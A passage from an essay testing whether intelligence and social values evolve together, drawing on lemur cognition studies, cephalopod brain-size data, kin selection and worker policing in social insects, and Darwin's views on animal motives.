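Even if crowding caused the difference in brain size, that would not show that larger brains go with a desire for company. The researchers counted aggression and submission, as well as friendlier contact, as social behaviour, and the crowded fish did not form stable groups. If either population showed signs of attachment, it was arguably the isolated one, whose smaller-brained fish shared a shell with a mate.

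### Lemurs that know who is watching

Group life might improve social skills without improving intelligence in general. This would help explain why researchers studying whole brains or mechanical puzzles often find no effect. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) tested the idea with six species whose typical groups range from 3 animals to nearly 16. Lemurs suit this test because their group size and brain size do not rise together, so researchers can separate their effects.

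In the social task, a lemur could steal food from either of two people. One could see the food and would pull it away if the lemur approached, while the other could not see it. In the easiest version, one person faced the food and the other had her back turned. In another version, both sat in profile, with one facing away from the food. In the hardest, both faced forward, but one wore a headband over her eyes and the other wore it over her mouth.

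Sixty lemurs, ten from each of six species, chose the safe food in 67.5 per cent of trials in the easiest version and 62.1 per cent in the profile version, but did no better than chance in the headband version. In the easiest version, ring-tailed lemurs, which live in the largest groups, chose correctly in 90 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent for ruffed lemurs, which live in groups of about five. Across the six species, scores in the easiest version were about 2.8 percentage points higher for each additional group member. This link remained when the researchers left out the ring-tailed lemurs.

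The non-social task was the same transparent-cylinder test as in the 36-species experiment. Group size did not predict how well a species did on it. The ruffed lemurs, which had the lowest scores in the social task, had the highest scores in this one. Among the 26 lemurs that took part in both tasks, those that did well in one were no more likely to do well in the other. Brain size did not predict success in either task.

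These results are far from certain because they come from only six species. The estimate of group size's effect on the cylinder task was so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the overall effect on the social task. The lemurs also lived in captivity, where species from large groups tended to have more companions, so lemurs of those species may have learned to watch others during their own lives.

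If the pattern holds, it can explain part of the conflict between the studies. Group life would improve the skills that animals use on each other, and the effect would appear in social tests but not in mechanical tests or measurements of the whole brain. The evolutionary version of the convergence claim would then have less support, because a lineage could become good at other kinds of problems without group life. The lemurs' social skill also involved stealing food unobserved, which an animal can do well without wanting company.

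### A model with a solitary route to large brains

Most of these studies started from a correlation and looked for an explanation afterwards. Muthukrishna and colleagues took the opposite approach in 2018 with a mathematical model of how brains, learning and group life evolve together. It rests on three assumptions:

1. Larger brains are costly, because they need more energy and take longer to develop.
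2. Larger brains can store and manage more useful knowledge, such as where to find food or how to avoid a predator.
3. More useful knowledge helps an animal to survive or to have more young.

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. According to the letter in Inference, the same amount of muscle needs less than 5 per cent as much. An animal should therefore have the smallest brain that lets it thrive, and a larger one can evolve only if the benefit of the extra knowledge outweighs the extra energy used.

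Each animal in the model has a brain size, a stock of knowledge and a tendency to learn from others or alone. How the population evolves depends on how accurately animals can copy each other, how well they can learn by themselves, and how much their knowledge improves survival, for instance by giving them access to more food.

The researchers simulated many combinations of these conditions, and most produced animals that learned mainly by themselves. A small range produced animals that relied mainly on each other, and a very narrow range produced the extreme dependence on shared knowledge found in humans. The researchers had set out to explain brain evolution in social animals, but found that large brains could also evolve in animals that learned alone, as long as learning brought them enough food in their habitat. Basava and colleagues call this the asocial brain hypothesis.

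In the model, whether group size and brain size are related may depend on whether animals learn from each other. Animals that learn from each other have more to copy in a larger group. Larger brains can also contribute to larger groups, because animals with larger brains know more, so more of them survive. Animals that learn alone gain no knowledge from their neighbours, so the relationship between group life and brain size should be weak, absent or even negative.

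Solitary learners should also have a short youth. They learn by trial and error, which is slow, so they gain less from a long period of exploration than animals that can copy experienced companions. They do better to start using what they know early.

The animals in this model have no motives, so it cannot directly support or refute the convergence claim. Other animals matter in it only as sources of information, so they have instrumental value at most. Where copying is unreliable or habitat matters more, intelligence can increase without any pressure towards group life.

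### Testing the model on cephalopods

Basava, Muthukrishna and colleagues tested the solitary route to large brains on cephalopods. They published their predictions before the analysis, which makes it harder to adjust a hypothesis to fit the results. They searched 3,933 papers for information on 115 traits, but had data on all 79 species for only three: habitat, depth and social life.

They measured brain size as the volume of the central brain and the optic lobes, the large structures behind the eyes. They corrected for shared ancestry and for the length of the mantle, the main part of the body. The table gives the main estimates, each with a range that has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value if the model is right.

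| Trait | Estimated link with brain size | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Living on or near the seafloor rather than in open water | 0.58 | 0.08 to 1.07 |
| Greater minimum depth | −0.17 | −0.28 to −0.04 |
| Gregarious rather than solitary life | −0.26 | −0.60 to 0.17 |
| More kinds of predator | 0.08 | −0.11 to 0.27 |
| More kinds of prey | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.25 |
| More kinds of defensive behaviour | −0.04 | −0.25 to 0.23 |
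| More kinds of foraging behaviour | −0.06 | −0.30 to 0.18 |

The estimates are in standard deviations of brain size on a logarithmic scale. Seafloor species had brains 0.58 standard deviations larger than those of open-water species of the same length. Each standard deviation increase in body length was associated with an increase of about 0.75 standard deviations in brain size.

Gregarious species tended to have slightly smaller brains than solitary ones, but the range for the estimated effect includes zero, so there may be no difference. A strong positive effect is unlikely, since even the top of the range is less than a third of the estimated effect of living on the seafloor. The result was similar for the 54 squid and cuttlefish alone (−0.24, range −0.76 to 0.25), so large-brained octopuses were not solely responsible for it. Species that merely tolerate company had somewhat larger brains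 than solitary ones, but there were only 11 such species and the range again includes zero.

These results fit the model but are not a strong test of it. The model allowed for a weak, absent or negative relationship between brain size and group life, so only a clear positive one would have contradicted it. Other ecological hypotheses also predict larger brains in rich habitats. The researchers did not measure how much food a habitat offers or how hard it is to find. They inferred this because shallow waters and the seafloor are generally richer and more varied. Their more direct measure of variety in the diet showed no link with brain size.

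The model predicts that species with larger brains should have more kinds of behaviour, but the estimates for defence and foraging were close to zero. Basava and colleagues attribute this to sparse and biased records, which is plausible because many cephalopods live where people rarely see them. Until someone collects better records, the study supports a conclusion about brain size more firmly than one about intelligence. The results for age at maturity were also mixed, since the oldest recorded age rose with brain size but the youngest did not.

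LSE's *New research finds ecological factors, not social behaviour, explain brain size* (2026) quotes Muthukrishna's conclusion that "there's more than one path to evolving intelligence". The octopuses' success in laboratory puzzles supports this conclusion better than the correlations do. The comparative study adds evidence that group living does not distinguish larger-brained cephalopod species from smaller-brained ones.

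### What the cephalopod data leave out

The 79 species sampled are only about a tenth of the roughly 820 living cephalopods. The sample included no gregarious octopuses, so the researchers could not compare social and solitary octopuses. Schooling occurs only in squid and cuttlefish and rarely differs between close relatives, which leaves few independent cases for estimating its effect on brain size.

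A school of squid is also very different from a troop of baboons. Amodio and colleagues describe cephalopod schools as anonymous, with no lasting bonds between members. A supporter of the social brain hypothesis could therefore argue that schooling makes none of the social demands the hypothesis is about. This is a fair defence of the hypothesis in primates, but it does not help the evolutionary version of the convergence claim, because if no cephalopod has had to manage lasting relationships, the whole group evolved large brains without them.

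Brain volume is an especially incomplete measure for octopuses because it leaves out the many nerve cells in their arms. Amodio and colleagues put the total in the octopus nervous system at up to 500 million. The largest common octopus in a 1959 dataset had a brain of only about half a cubic centimetre, and its two optic lobes made up more than half of that. A species could therefore have a large brain in this study mainly because it processes a lot of visual information.

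Brain proportions also vary with a species' way of life. In *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods*, Ponte, Taite and colleagues (2021) sorted 52 species into ten groups by the relative size of their brain regions. They concluded that ancestry alone could not explain the groups, and that adaptation to different habitats probably played a part. Habitat was also important in the whole-brain study. However, Ponte, Taite and colleagues could include fewer than 30 species when they corrected for ancestry.

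The measurements can be unreliable. Basava and colleagues had only one specimen for most species. They also found that another team had misread percentages in the 1959 dataset as volumes. For one cuttlefish, the error gave a brain volume of 493 cubic millimetres instead of about 129.

The study cannot show that seafloor life caused large brains. Species that already had large brains may have been better able to settle there, or seafloor life may be correlated with some other trait that affects the brain. Basava and colleagues accept that their data fit all of these explanations.

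### Shells, predators and dangerous mates

Amodio and colleagues use the loss of the shell to explain both the intelligence and the short lives of cephalopods. Their account starts around 530 million years ago, when snail-like ancestors began to use their shells for floating instead of protection. These animals' brains probably became more centralized at about this time, because they needed to coordinate their arms and find their way through open water. When the ancestors of octopuses later lost the shell, flexible behaviour helped them hide, escape and get at difficult prey.

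The nautilus fits this account because it kept its outer shell and has a much simpler brain. Excluding the optic lobes, Ponte and colleagues count 12 lobes in the nautilus brain and 24 in the octopus brain.

Sea slugs are the most serious problem for the account. Several groups also lost their shells, but none evolved a large brain or very flexible behaviour. Many protect themselves with poison instead. Amodio and colleagues reply that cephalopods already had fairly complex brains when they lost their shells, so they could evolve larger ones, while sea slugs had to find another defence. Some sea slugs may also have become poisonous before they lost the shell. The reply is plausible, but it means that losing a shell does not by itself produce intelligence. Researchers also disagree about whether competition with fish and other marine vertebrates drove the changes in the shell.

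Basava and colleagues' data offer only a weak test of predators' role in brain size. Species with more kinds of predator had slightly larger brains, but the uncertainty range for this association included zero. Many records were missing, and the number of kinds of predator is a poor measure of how often an animal faces attack.

Amodio and colleagues leave some room for social causes of cephalopod intelligence. Cephalopods mate with many partners, compete with rivals and risk being eaten by a mate, so quick and flexible decisions could improve their chances of breeding. A defender of the evolutionary version could cite this as evidence that even octopus intelligence is partly social. But these encounters would favour animals that can judge, deceive and escape from others, which gives an octopus no reason to value company and would probably make it more wary.

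Predators may have had nearly the opposite effect on primates. Amodio and colleagues cite Dunbar and Shultz's proposal that primates first formed larger groups for protection, and that group life then favoured larger brains. If both accounts are right, predators contributed to intelligence in both lineages but led to lasting social groups only in primates.

### How many times solitary intelligence evolved

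Cephalopods are one clear case of intelligence evolving in animals that mostly live alone. They count as a single case because octopuses, squid and cuttlefish share an ancestor that probably already had a fairly complex brain. Several cephalopod lineages may have evolved larger brains since then, but each would have started from that ancestor's brain.

Carnivores might add one or two cases. Bears and musteloids have relatively large brains and did well with the puzzle boxes, and the fossil evidence does not link increases in relative brain size to group living. However, they may have inherited some of their abilities from a common ancestor, and mothers raise the young in all of these species. Solitary reptiles would add a case only if there were evidence that they are highly intelligent, and orangutans probably inherited much of their intelligence from social apes.

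Among social animals, Amodio and colleagues list apes, whales and dolphins, elephants, the crow family and parrots as lineages with complex cognition. By this count, complex cognition evolved about five times in social lineages and between one and three times in solitary ones. This contradicts the view that intelligence, at least at the levels animals reach, evolves only in social lineages, but it fits the weaker view that intelligence usually evolves in them.

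A handful of cases cannot establish how strong that tendency is. Many of the social lineages also faced difficult foraging problems, so their intelligence may not have come from group life. The count may also be biased, since Basava and colleagues note that research on brain evolution has favoured animals similar to humans. Researchers who mostly study social mammals and birds may have overlooked some intelligent solitary animals.

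## Eusocial insects and close cooperation with small brains

The double dissociation requires both intelligent solitary animals and animals that cooperate closely without much intelligence. The usual candidates for the second group are ants, termites, and the social bees and wasps. Biologists understand fairly well how these insects cooperate and why their cooperation evolved, and neither explanation requires the insects to reason about what they are doing. Their intelligence is harder to judge. Some bees learn much better than people expected, and a colony can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

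### What colonies achieve

In a large colony of ants or honeybees, one or a few queens lay nearly all the eggs. The workers, all female, raise the young, defend the nest and find food, and some specialise in a single job. Workers of some stingless bees are completely sterile. A honeybee worker that stings a mammal usually dies, because her barbed sting stays in the skin and tears out of her body.

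Colonies also build on a large scale. One Australian termite species makes nests several metres high with many chambers. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* explains that each termite drops pellets of soil where it smells an attractive scent. The scent marks places where termites have already built, so more pellets pile up there and form walls and pillars without any termite needing to know what the finished nest should look like.

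Even telling members from outsiders takes little thought. Ants from the same colony share a smell, and an ant compares each ant it meets with that smell, so it needs no more memory in a colony of a million than in one of a hundred. Recordings from one species suggest that the smell sensors on the antennae adapt to the smells around them, so some of the sorting may happen before any signal reaches the brain.

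### How a swarm chooses a home

When a honeybee colony outgrows its nest, the old queen usually leaves with thousands of workers. They settle in a cluster, often on a branch, while a few hundred scouts look for a new home, such as a hollow tree. Most scouts inspect only one or two sites, and some of these are too small or too exposed.

A scout that has found a possible site returns and performs a waggle dance on the surface of the cluster. She repeats a figure-of-eight circuit and waggles her body along the middle stretch. The angle of this stretch shows the direction of the site, and how long she waggles shows the distance. Other scouts follow the dance and fly out to inspect the site.

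The biologist Thomas Seeley and others have worked out how these dances lead to a decision. A scout dances more circuits for a better site. She dances fewer circuits after each return trip to the site and eventually stops, however good it is. Another scout that follows her dance judges the site for herself before dancing for it.

Suppose one scout dances 90 circuits for a good site and another dances 45 for a mediocre one, and each scout's dance shrinks by 15 circuits after every trip. The first scout will make 90 + 75 + 60 + 45 + 30 + 15 = 315 circuits, and the second will make 45 + 30 + 15 = 90. The first dance for the good site is only twice as long, but the site gets three and a half times as many circuits in total. It attracts more scouts, which add their own dances, while interest in the mediocre site dies out without any bee having to compare the two.

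The search ends when enough scouts, roughly 20 or 30, are at one site at the same time. These scouts then return to the cluster and make a piping sound that prompts the other bees to warm up their flight muscles, and the swarm takes off. If fewer scouts were enough, the swarm would move sooner, but it would more often settle for a poor site that scouts happened to find early.

Argentine ants find short routes between their nests in a similar way. As they walk, they leave a scent that attracts other ants and slowly evaporates. If equal numbers of ants take a one-metre route and a two-metre route, those on the shorter route finish each trip in half the time, so they pass each point twice as often and keep the scent there stronger. More ants then choose the short route, and the scent on the long one fades. The trail acts as a memory outside the ants' brains, and no ant has to measure either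 route.

### Why helping evolves without reasoning

A sterile worker has no offspring, so it is not obvious how natural selection could produce one. William Hamilton, a British biologist, gave the standard explanation in 1964. A gene can spread if it makes an animal help relatives that carry copies of the same gene. According to Hamilton's rule, help evolves when

relatedness × benefit > cost

The cost is the number of offspring the helper gives up, and the benefit is the number of extra offspring its relative has because of the help. Relatedness measures how much of their genetic material the two share through recent common descent. In most animals it is 0.5 for full siblings and 0.25 for half-siblings. If an animal gives up one offspring so that its full sister can have three more, relatedness times benefit is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is more than the cost of 1, so selection favours helping.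 For a half-sister, the product is only 0.75, and selection favours not helping.

No animal has to do this calculation. A gene that makes a young wasp feed any larvae in the nest where she grew up will mostly benefit her siblings, whether or not she can recognise them. The gene spreads because it helps her relatives, and she doesn't need to know what a relative is.

The figures differ slightly for ants, bees and wasps because their males develop from unfertilised eggs. A male therefore has only one set of genes, which he passes on whole to each daughter. Two workers with the same father share all their paternal genes, which are half of their total, and on average half of their maternal genes, so their relatedness is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. A worker's relatedness to her brother is only 0.25, because he has none of her father's genes. If the colony raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, a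 worker's average relatedness to them is 0.5, the same as to her own offspring.

Suppose a worker could raise four offspring of her own but instead helps the queen raise five more siblings. If the queen has mated once, the siblings count for 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in shared genes and the offspring for only 4 × 0.5 = 2, so selection favours helping. If the queen has mated with ten males, most sisters are half-sisters, and the average relatedness to siblings falls to 0.275. The worker would then have to help raise eight more siblings to make up for the four offspring.

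This is why many biologists think that sterile workers first evolved where queens mated only once. *Monogamy promotes altruistic sterility in insect societies* reports a strong association between monogamy and helping siblings in insects, birds and mammals. *The evolution of non-reproductive workers in insect colonies with haplodiploid genetics* points out that the argument depends on the assumption that eggs laid by workers compete equally with the queen's eggs. Termites are eusocial and their males have fathers, so eusociality does not require the unusual genetics of ants and bees, whose males develop from unfertilized eggs.

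### How workers police each other

Relatedness can also create conflict between workers. In most species of ants, bees and wasps, workers can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Each worker would pass on more of her genes through her own son (relatedness 0.5) than through the queen's son (0.25). Whether the other workers lose genetically when she lays an egg depends on how many males the queen has mated with.

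A worker's relatedness to a sister's son is half her relatedness to the sister, because he gets half of his mother's genes and has no father. If the queen mated once, this is 0.75 ÷ 2 = 0.375. If the queen mated with *n* males that father equal numbers of workers, only about one in *n* of a worker's sisters shares her father, so the worker's average relatedness to a sister's son is 0.125 + 0.25/*n*.

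| Males the queen has mated with | Relatedness to the queen's son | Average relatedness to a sister's son | Effect on a worker's genes if a sister's son replaces the queen's son |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 | Gain of 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | None |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | Loss of 0.0625 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | Loss of 0.1 |
| Very many | 0.25 | Close to 0.125 | Loss close to 0.125 |

In some social insects, workers keep each other from reproducing, which biologists call worker policing. Honeybee queens mate with many males, so a gene that makes workers destroy each other's eggs can spread, even though each worker would still gain by laying eggs herself. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) reports that honeybee workers eat such eggs, usually within hours, and that workers in some ant species mutilate a nestmate they catch laying. *Mechanisms of social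 regulation change across colony development in an ant* describes attacks on workers whose ovaries have become active.

If relatedness were the whole explanation, workers should produce most of the males wherever the queen has mated once. *Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* (Hammond and Keller, 2004) compared genetic data on 50 species of ants, bees and wasps. In 43 of them, workers were more closely related to other workers' sons than to the queen's sons, but in 30 of these 43 species workers produced less than 10 per cent of the males. Across all 50 species, relatedness did not predict how many males the workers produced. A sample of this size would probably reveal a large effect but could miss a small one.

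Hammond and Keller think worker reproduction also makes the colony less productive. A worker that lays eggs and competes for rank spends less time gathering food and caring for the young. Workers might also lay more male eggs than the colony can raise, or replace the queen's female eggs with their own male ones. If these losses are large, policing can benefit workers even when the queen has mated only once. European hornets fit this explanation, since their queens mate once but their workers still police each other.

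Policing can make workers less likely to lay at all. Suppose only one in 50 worker-laid eggs survives. An egg's expected value to the worker that lays it is then 0.5 ÷ 50 = 0.01. If she could use the same effort to raise the queen's expected number of surviving sons by 0.05, this would be worth 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125, so she would do better to work. *When Resistance Is Useless* reaches the same general conclusion with mathematical models. Wenseleers and Ratnieks (2006), in *Enforced altruism in insect societies*, compared ten wasp species and the honeybee and found that, as such models predict, a smaller share of workers laid eggs in species where workers were better at killing each other's eggs. Eleven species is a small sample, but the result suggests that much of the workers' restraint depends on enforcement.

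Kinship still matters, because a worker that gives up laying usually helps to raise siblings. Ratnieks's laboratory at the University of Sussex describes workers as oppressed to some degree, but adds that they "are not working as slaves". Honeybee colonies are therefore peaceful partly because their members share genes and partly because workers' eggs are destroyed. Unrelated animals that could not police each other would lack both supports for cooperation, however intelligent they were.

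### Whether colonies can manage with smaller brains

If insect cooperation needed much intelligence, social insects should have larger brains than their solitary relatives, or at least larger mushroom bodies. This idea is older than the social brain hypothesis in primates. In 1850, the French zoologist Félix Dujardin reported that mushroom bodies made up about a fifth of the brain in social bees and were far smaller in cockchafer beetles. He thought an insect's intelligence lay in its mushroom bodies.

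Dujardin compared very distant relatives, and a better comparison has since undermined the link between mushroom bodies and social life. In *Parasitoidism, not sociality, is associated with the evolution of elaborate mushroom bodies*, Farris and Schulmeister (2010) examined 22 species of the order that includes ants, bees and wasps. Large, elaborate mushroom bodies were as common in the solitary species as in the social ones. They evolved when some solitary wasps stopped feeding on plants and became parasitoids, whose young feed on other insects. This happened about 90 million years before social life evolved in the order.

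Parasitoid wasp mothers have to find and overpower prey, and many also have to remember where their nests are. The ancestors of ants and social bees could have inherited large mushroom bodies from such wasps. Later single-cell evidence fits this account. In *The brain atlas of a subsocial bee reflects that of eusocial Hymenoptera*, Pyenson, Huisken and colleagues (2024) analysed gene activity in more than 8,000 brain cells from a small carpenter bee, a species in which mothers care for their young but there is no worker caste. Some of its main cell types closely resembled those of honeybees and ants.

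Group life might even reduce the need for brain tissue. O'Donnell, Bulova and colleagues (2015), in *Distributed cognition and social brains*, compared 29 species of wasps and found that the mushroom bodies took up a smaller share of the brain in social species than in solitary ones. To explain this, they proposed the distributed cognition hypothesis, which holds that a member of a colony can rely on what others find out and do, while a solitary wasp has to do everything herself. In Drexel University's *Do Insect Societies Share Brain Power?*, O'Donnell contrasted insect colonies, which are usually families that succeed or fail together, with vertebrate groups, in which unrelated animals compete and form alliances.

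The wasp study is weaker evidence than the number of species suggests, because social life evolved only once in the sample. The difference was not statistically significant after correcting for shared ancestry. Colony size had no detectable effect among the social species, whose colonies ranged from about 20 workers to 4,000. If larger colonies can share more of the work, we might expect their members to have the smallest mushroom bodies. O'Donnell and colleagues argued that even small colonies gain the benefit, which would explain the result but makes the hypothesis harder to test.

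Two sweat bee species showed the opposite pattern. *The Loss of Sociality Is Accompanied by Reduced Neural Investment* (Pahlke, Seid and colleagues, 2020) compared *Augochlorella aurata*, whose queens have about four workers, with *Augochlora pura*, which descends from social ancestors but now lives alone. The researchers caught seven females of each species in early summer, before the social bees had any adult workers, so all the females were living alone. This matters because *Age-related differences in learning, memory and brain plasticity* reports that the mushroom bodies of both social and solitary bees grow with experience.

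In the social species, the input region of the mushroom bodies took up 8 per cent of the brain, compared with 5.3 per cent in the solitary one. All seven social bees had a higher share than any of the solitary bees. But the region's volume was not clearly smaller in the solitary species (0.012 cubic millimetres, compared with 0.014). The solitary bees were larger and their brains were about 29 per cent larger, which accounts for much of the lower share. Like the wasp study, this comparison covers only one evolutionary change, so any other difference between the two species could explain the result.

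Colony size might reconcile the findings on wasps and sweat bees. Wulfila Gronenberg and Andre Riveros predicted that brains should grow when insects first form small groups, since each member still does every job and also has to deal with companions. In large colonies with a strict division of labour, brains should shrink again. An orchid bee with very small colonies may fit the first part of the prediction. Yamhure-Ramírez, Wainwright and Ramírez (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism and morphological integration in the orchid bee brain*, found that the mushroom bodies were about 1.2 times as large in females, which live with one or two daughters, as in the solitary males, after allowing for the size of the rest of the brain. But only females have to find their way back to a nest, so the difference may be unrelated to living with others.

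Perl, Coto and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants*, tested whether colony size affects the brain in 11 species that all eat mainly seeds and live in similar grasslands. Species with larger colonies had heavier brains, but only because their workers were larger. Colony size was not related to brain mass relative to body mass, or to how much energy the brain used. In the species with the smallest workers, the brain used 38 per cent of a resting ant's energy, so even a modest reduction in brain tissue would have saved these ants valuable energy. The study cannot rule out an effect of moving from solitary to social life, because all harvester ants are social.

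Mole-rats offer a test of the distributed cognition hypothesis outside the insects, because the naked mole-rat and one of its relatives are often called eusocial. O'Donnell told National Geographic that if the hypothesis was right, mole-rats should follow a pattern similar to that of his wasps. *Sociality does not drive the evolution of large brains* (Kverková, Bělíková and colleagues, 2018) examined the brains of 11 mole-rat species, from strictly solitary to eusocial. All of them live underground and eat similar food, so habitat and diet are unlikely to explain differences between their brains.

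Solitary mole-rats had more nerve cells in the forebrain than social ones, but they also had larger bodies. After adjusting for body size, Kverková and colleagues found no clear difference between solitary and social species in brain size or number of nerve cells. These results contradict the social brain hypothesis, and they support the distributed cognition hypothesis only if absolute numbers of nerve cells are the right measure. Kverková and colleagues suggest that group life favours larger brains only when animals can gain by outmanoeuvring each other. Mole-rats have little to gain this way in a colony where one pair does all the breeding and the helpers are its offspring.

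Some insects fit this suggestion. In one tropical bee whose females sometimes share a nest, dominant breeders have larger mushroom bodies than either their subordinates or females that breed alone. Several social wasps show a similar difference between breeders and workers. Dominant females may need larger mushroom bodies to compete for rank, or they may develop them after winning. Either way, the enlargement is associated with competition within the group rather than with giving up breeding.

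New forms of cooperation may also need only small changes in wiring, which measurements of brain volume would miss. The waggle dance draws on at least five senses, but researchers who traced the relevant nerve pathways found none unique to dancing bees. Some paper wasps recognise each other's faces, but the visual parts of their brains are no larger than those of close relatives that cannot. *An Exploration of the Social Brain Hypothesis in Insects* notes that an artificial network needs only a few hundred units to recognise faces.

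### How clever a single bee can be

A small brain does not prove low intelligence, and individual insects have done well in many tests. Some have learned to count landmarks, judge time intervals or follow an abstract rule, and bumblebees find efficient routes between several flowers.

In a 2017 experiment, Olli Loukola and colleagues gave bumblebees sugar water for moving a small ball to the centre of a platform. Bees that had watched another bee do this learned the task better than bees that had seen the ball moved by a hidden magnet or had seen no demonstration. The demonstrators had always moved the farthest of three balls, because the researchers had glued the other two down. When all three balls were free, the observers usually moved the nearest one, even if it was a different colour. This achieved the same result more easily than copying the demonstrator exactly.

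Bees do not roll balls to get food in nature, so the experiment meets Dornhaus's standard of solving an unfamiliar problem. But it does not show that the bees worked out the solution in advance. A bee that had learned that a ball at the centre brings sugar might use the nearest ball because it reached that one first.

Alice Bridges and colleagues published a harder test in 2024. A bumblebee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to reach sugar. Bees without a demonstrator never solved the puzzle, even in colonies that had access to it for many days. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily adding a reward for the first step. Yet five of 15 untrained bees learned both steps from these demonstrators without receiving the extra reward.

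Bumblebees can therefore learn from a companion what they would be unlikely to discover alone. This gives some support to the technology version of the convergence claim, which depends on individuals passing knowledge to each other. But the knowledge came from human trainers, and nobody has shown that wild bumblebees build up techniques this way.

These experiments make bumblebees a poor example of a social animal with little intelligence. Leafcutter ants are a safer choice, although they may seem simple partly because researchers have tested them less. But even an intelligent social insect can support the argument if its cooperation does not result from its intelligence, and bees meet this condition. Individual bees show their intelligence mostly in finding food, while following the rules behind swarming and policing requires little intelligence, and a bumblebee could feed her sisters even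 if she could not learn to roll a ball.

### The colony as the unit of intelligence

A more serious objection is that testing one ant at a time may be like testing one nerve cell. On this view, we should ask how intelligent the colony is, and a colony that farms fungus or chooses well between nest sites might be quite intelligent.

In an experiment published in PNAS in 2024, Tabea Dreyer and colleagues gave longhorn crazy ants and human volunteers the same puzzle, scaled to their size. They had to move a T-shaped load through two narrow openings between three chambers, which required the right sequence of turns. Both species attempted the puzzle alone, in small groups and in large groups.

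Large groups of ants did better than small ones at moving a load through the puzzle, although no single ant understood the layout. When many ants pull together, the load tends to keep moving in the same direction after it hits a wall, so the group slides along the wall and finds openings that a few ants would miss. The researchers describe this persistence as the group's short-term memory. People did better than ants on average because they could see how the puzzle worked. But human groups did not improve with size in the same way, and they did worse when the researchers restricted their communication. They tended to agree on the most obvious move, which was often wrong.

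A group of ants can therefore have an ability that its members lack. The ability is fairly narrow, because these ants move large loads past obstacles whenever they bring food home. A test of general problem solving would be whether a colony can also handle problems unlike any its ancestors met. Swarms and trail networks have the same limit. They are very good at choosing a nest or a route, but the rules they use to do so would be useless for most other problems.

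Treating the colony as one intelligent being would also change what counts as social behaviour. Cooperation between workers would be like cooperation between the cells of a body, which we don't count as social. We would instead have to look at how colonies treat each other, and many ants use their colony's smell to identify outsiders and attack them. Colonies of such ants would move to the other side of the double dissociation, because they would count as fairly intelligent beings that live alone and fight their neighbours rather than as groups of social animals with little intelligence.

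Such a colony is intelligent only because its members cooperate, and a defender of the convergence claim could cite this as evidence that intelligence depends on cooperation. But the convergence claim requires a being to become intelligent first and then come to value others. In the colony, kinship and policing kept the workers cooperating before the colony could solve problems, and its problem-solving ability grew out of what they did.

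The comparison with a body is also imperfect because honeybee workers, unlike liver cells, can produce their own offspring. They sometimes lay eggs, which other workers destroy. The degree to which a colony is a single being probably varies by species. A honeybee swarm comes close because it travels, settles and reproduces as a whole. In a small nest of paper wasps, where females recognize each other's faces and fight over who breeds, it makes more sense to treat each wasp as a separate animal with companions.

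## From animal behaviour to values

A honeybee worker spends most of her life working for her family, and the octopuses of Jervis Bay spend much of their day keeping neighbours at a distance. The convergence claim, however, is about what intelligent beings value for its own sake. Anyone who uses these animals as evidence against it has to infer what they want from how they live. The inference has six steps:

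1. Octopuses are intelligent, and ants are much less so.
2. Octopuses mostly live alone, and ants cooperate closely.
3. An animal that lives alone does not value company for its own sake.
4. An animal that cooperates closely values cooperation for its own sake.
5. So octopuses have intelligence without social values, and ants have social values without much intelligence.
6. So neither intelligence nor social values requires the other.

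Observation and experiment support the first two premises fairly well. The third and fourth are assumptions about the minds behind the behaviour, and both are doubtful.

### Whether ants value anything

Premise 4 fails if ants have no values at all. In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Darwin thought that animals often follow an instinct without feeling pleasure or pain, and gave the example of a caged squirrel that pats nuts as if to bury them. He thought a bee or an ant probably does much the same when it "blindly follows its instincts". In *Evolution and Ethics and Other Essays*, the zoologist Thomas Huxley attributed the hive to an "organic necessity" that drives each member to act for the good of the whole, and he left open whether bees can feel or think.

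One reply is that an animal can value something without thinking about it. Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) describes a "basic evaluative tendency" as an unreflective, wordless tendency to experience something as called for. A bird might have one if it feels a pull towards feeding its young. If a worker ant feels a similar pull towards a hungry larva, she has a simple kind of value. It would be a final value if she wants to feed the larva for its own sake rather than to gain something by it.

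However, we do not know whether a worker insect feels anything when she feeds a larva. A thermostat also responds to its surroundings without a further reward, and nobody supposes that it values warmth. We cannot find out by watching the worker, because she would do the same thing whether she felt an urge to feed the larva or acted from a reflex she did not experience.

Ants therefore show that social behaviour can occur independently of intelligence, but they may not show that social values can. This weaker conclusion still matters because it means close cooperation is poor evidence of social values.

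### Whether solitary animals would like company

Premise 3 has a different problem, which is that an animal may live alone because its food is scattered, even though it would enjoy company. Suppose a bear finds 20 kilograms of berries a day alone, but only 12 when it has to share each patch. If it valued a day's company as much as 5 kilograms of berries, it would still live alone, because it would lose 8 by sharing. Its solitude shows only that it values a day's company at less than 8 kilograms of berries.

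We learn more from animals that avoid company even when they could easily have it, as the octopuses of Jervis Bay mostly do. These animals probably like company only weakly, if at all. The same may not be true of other solitary animals, since sun bears played together once people housed them in groups.

Scattered food may also explain why an animal does not want company. Darwin thought that pleasure in company evolved to bring together animals that would benefit from living in groups, much as hunger evolved to make animals eat. Where group life protected its members, those that "cared least for their comrades" wandered off and died in greater numbers. Animals that lose food by living together would face no such pressure, and selection might even favour those that disliked company. In that case, the animal lives alone both because its food is scattered and because it does not care for company.

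This reply makes premise 3 more plausible but does not prove it, because selection can also leave in place a desire that an animal rarely has a chance to act on. Darwin was too confident about the motives of solitary animals. He considered it certain that social animals feel a love for each other that adults of non-social species do not. His examples of non-social species were tigers and lions, which he thought felt sympathy only for their own young. But lions live in groups, so he misjudged their motives partly because he was wrong about how they live.

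The remaining conclusion is that intelligence at the level octopuses reach does not bring a desire for company strong enough to outweigh the ordinary disadvantages of living together. A defender of the convergence claim could still say that octopuses value company a little, but the claim would be almost impossible to test if that value were too weak to affect how they live.

### How Darwin thought a conscience develops

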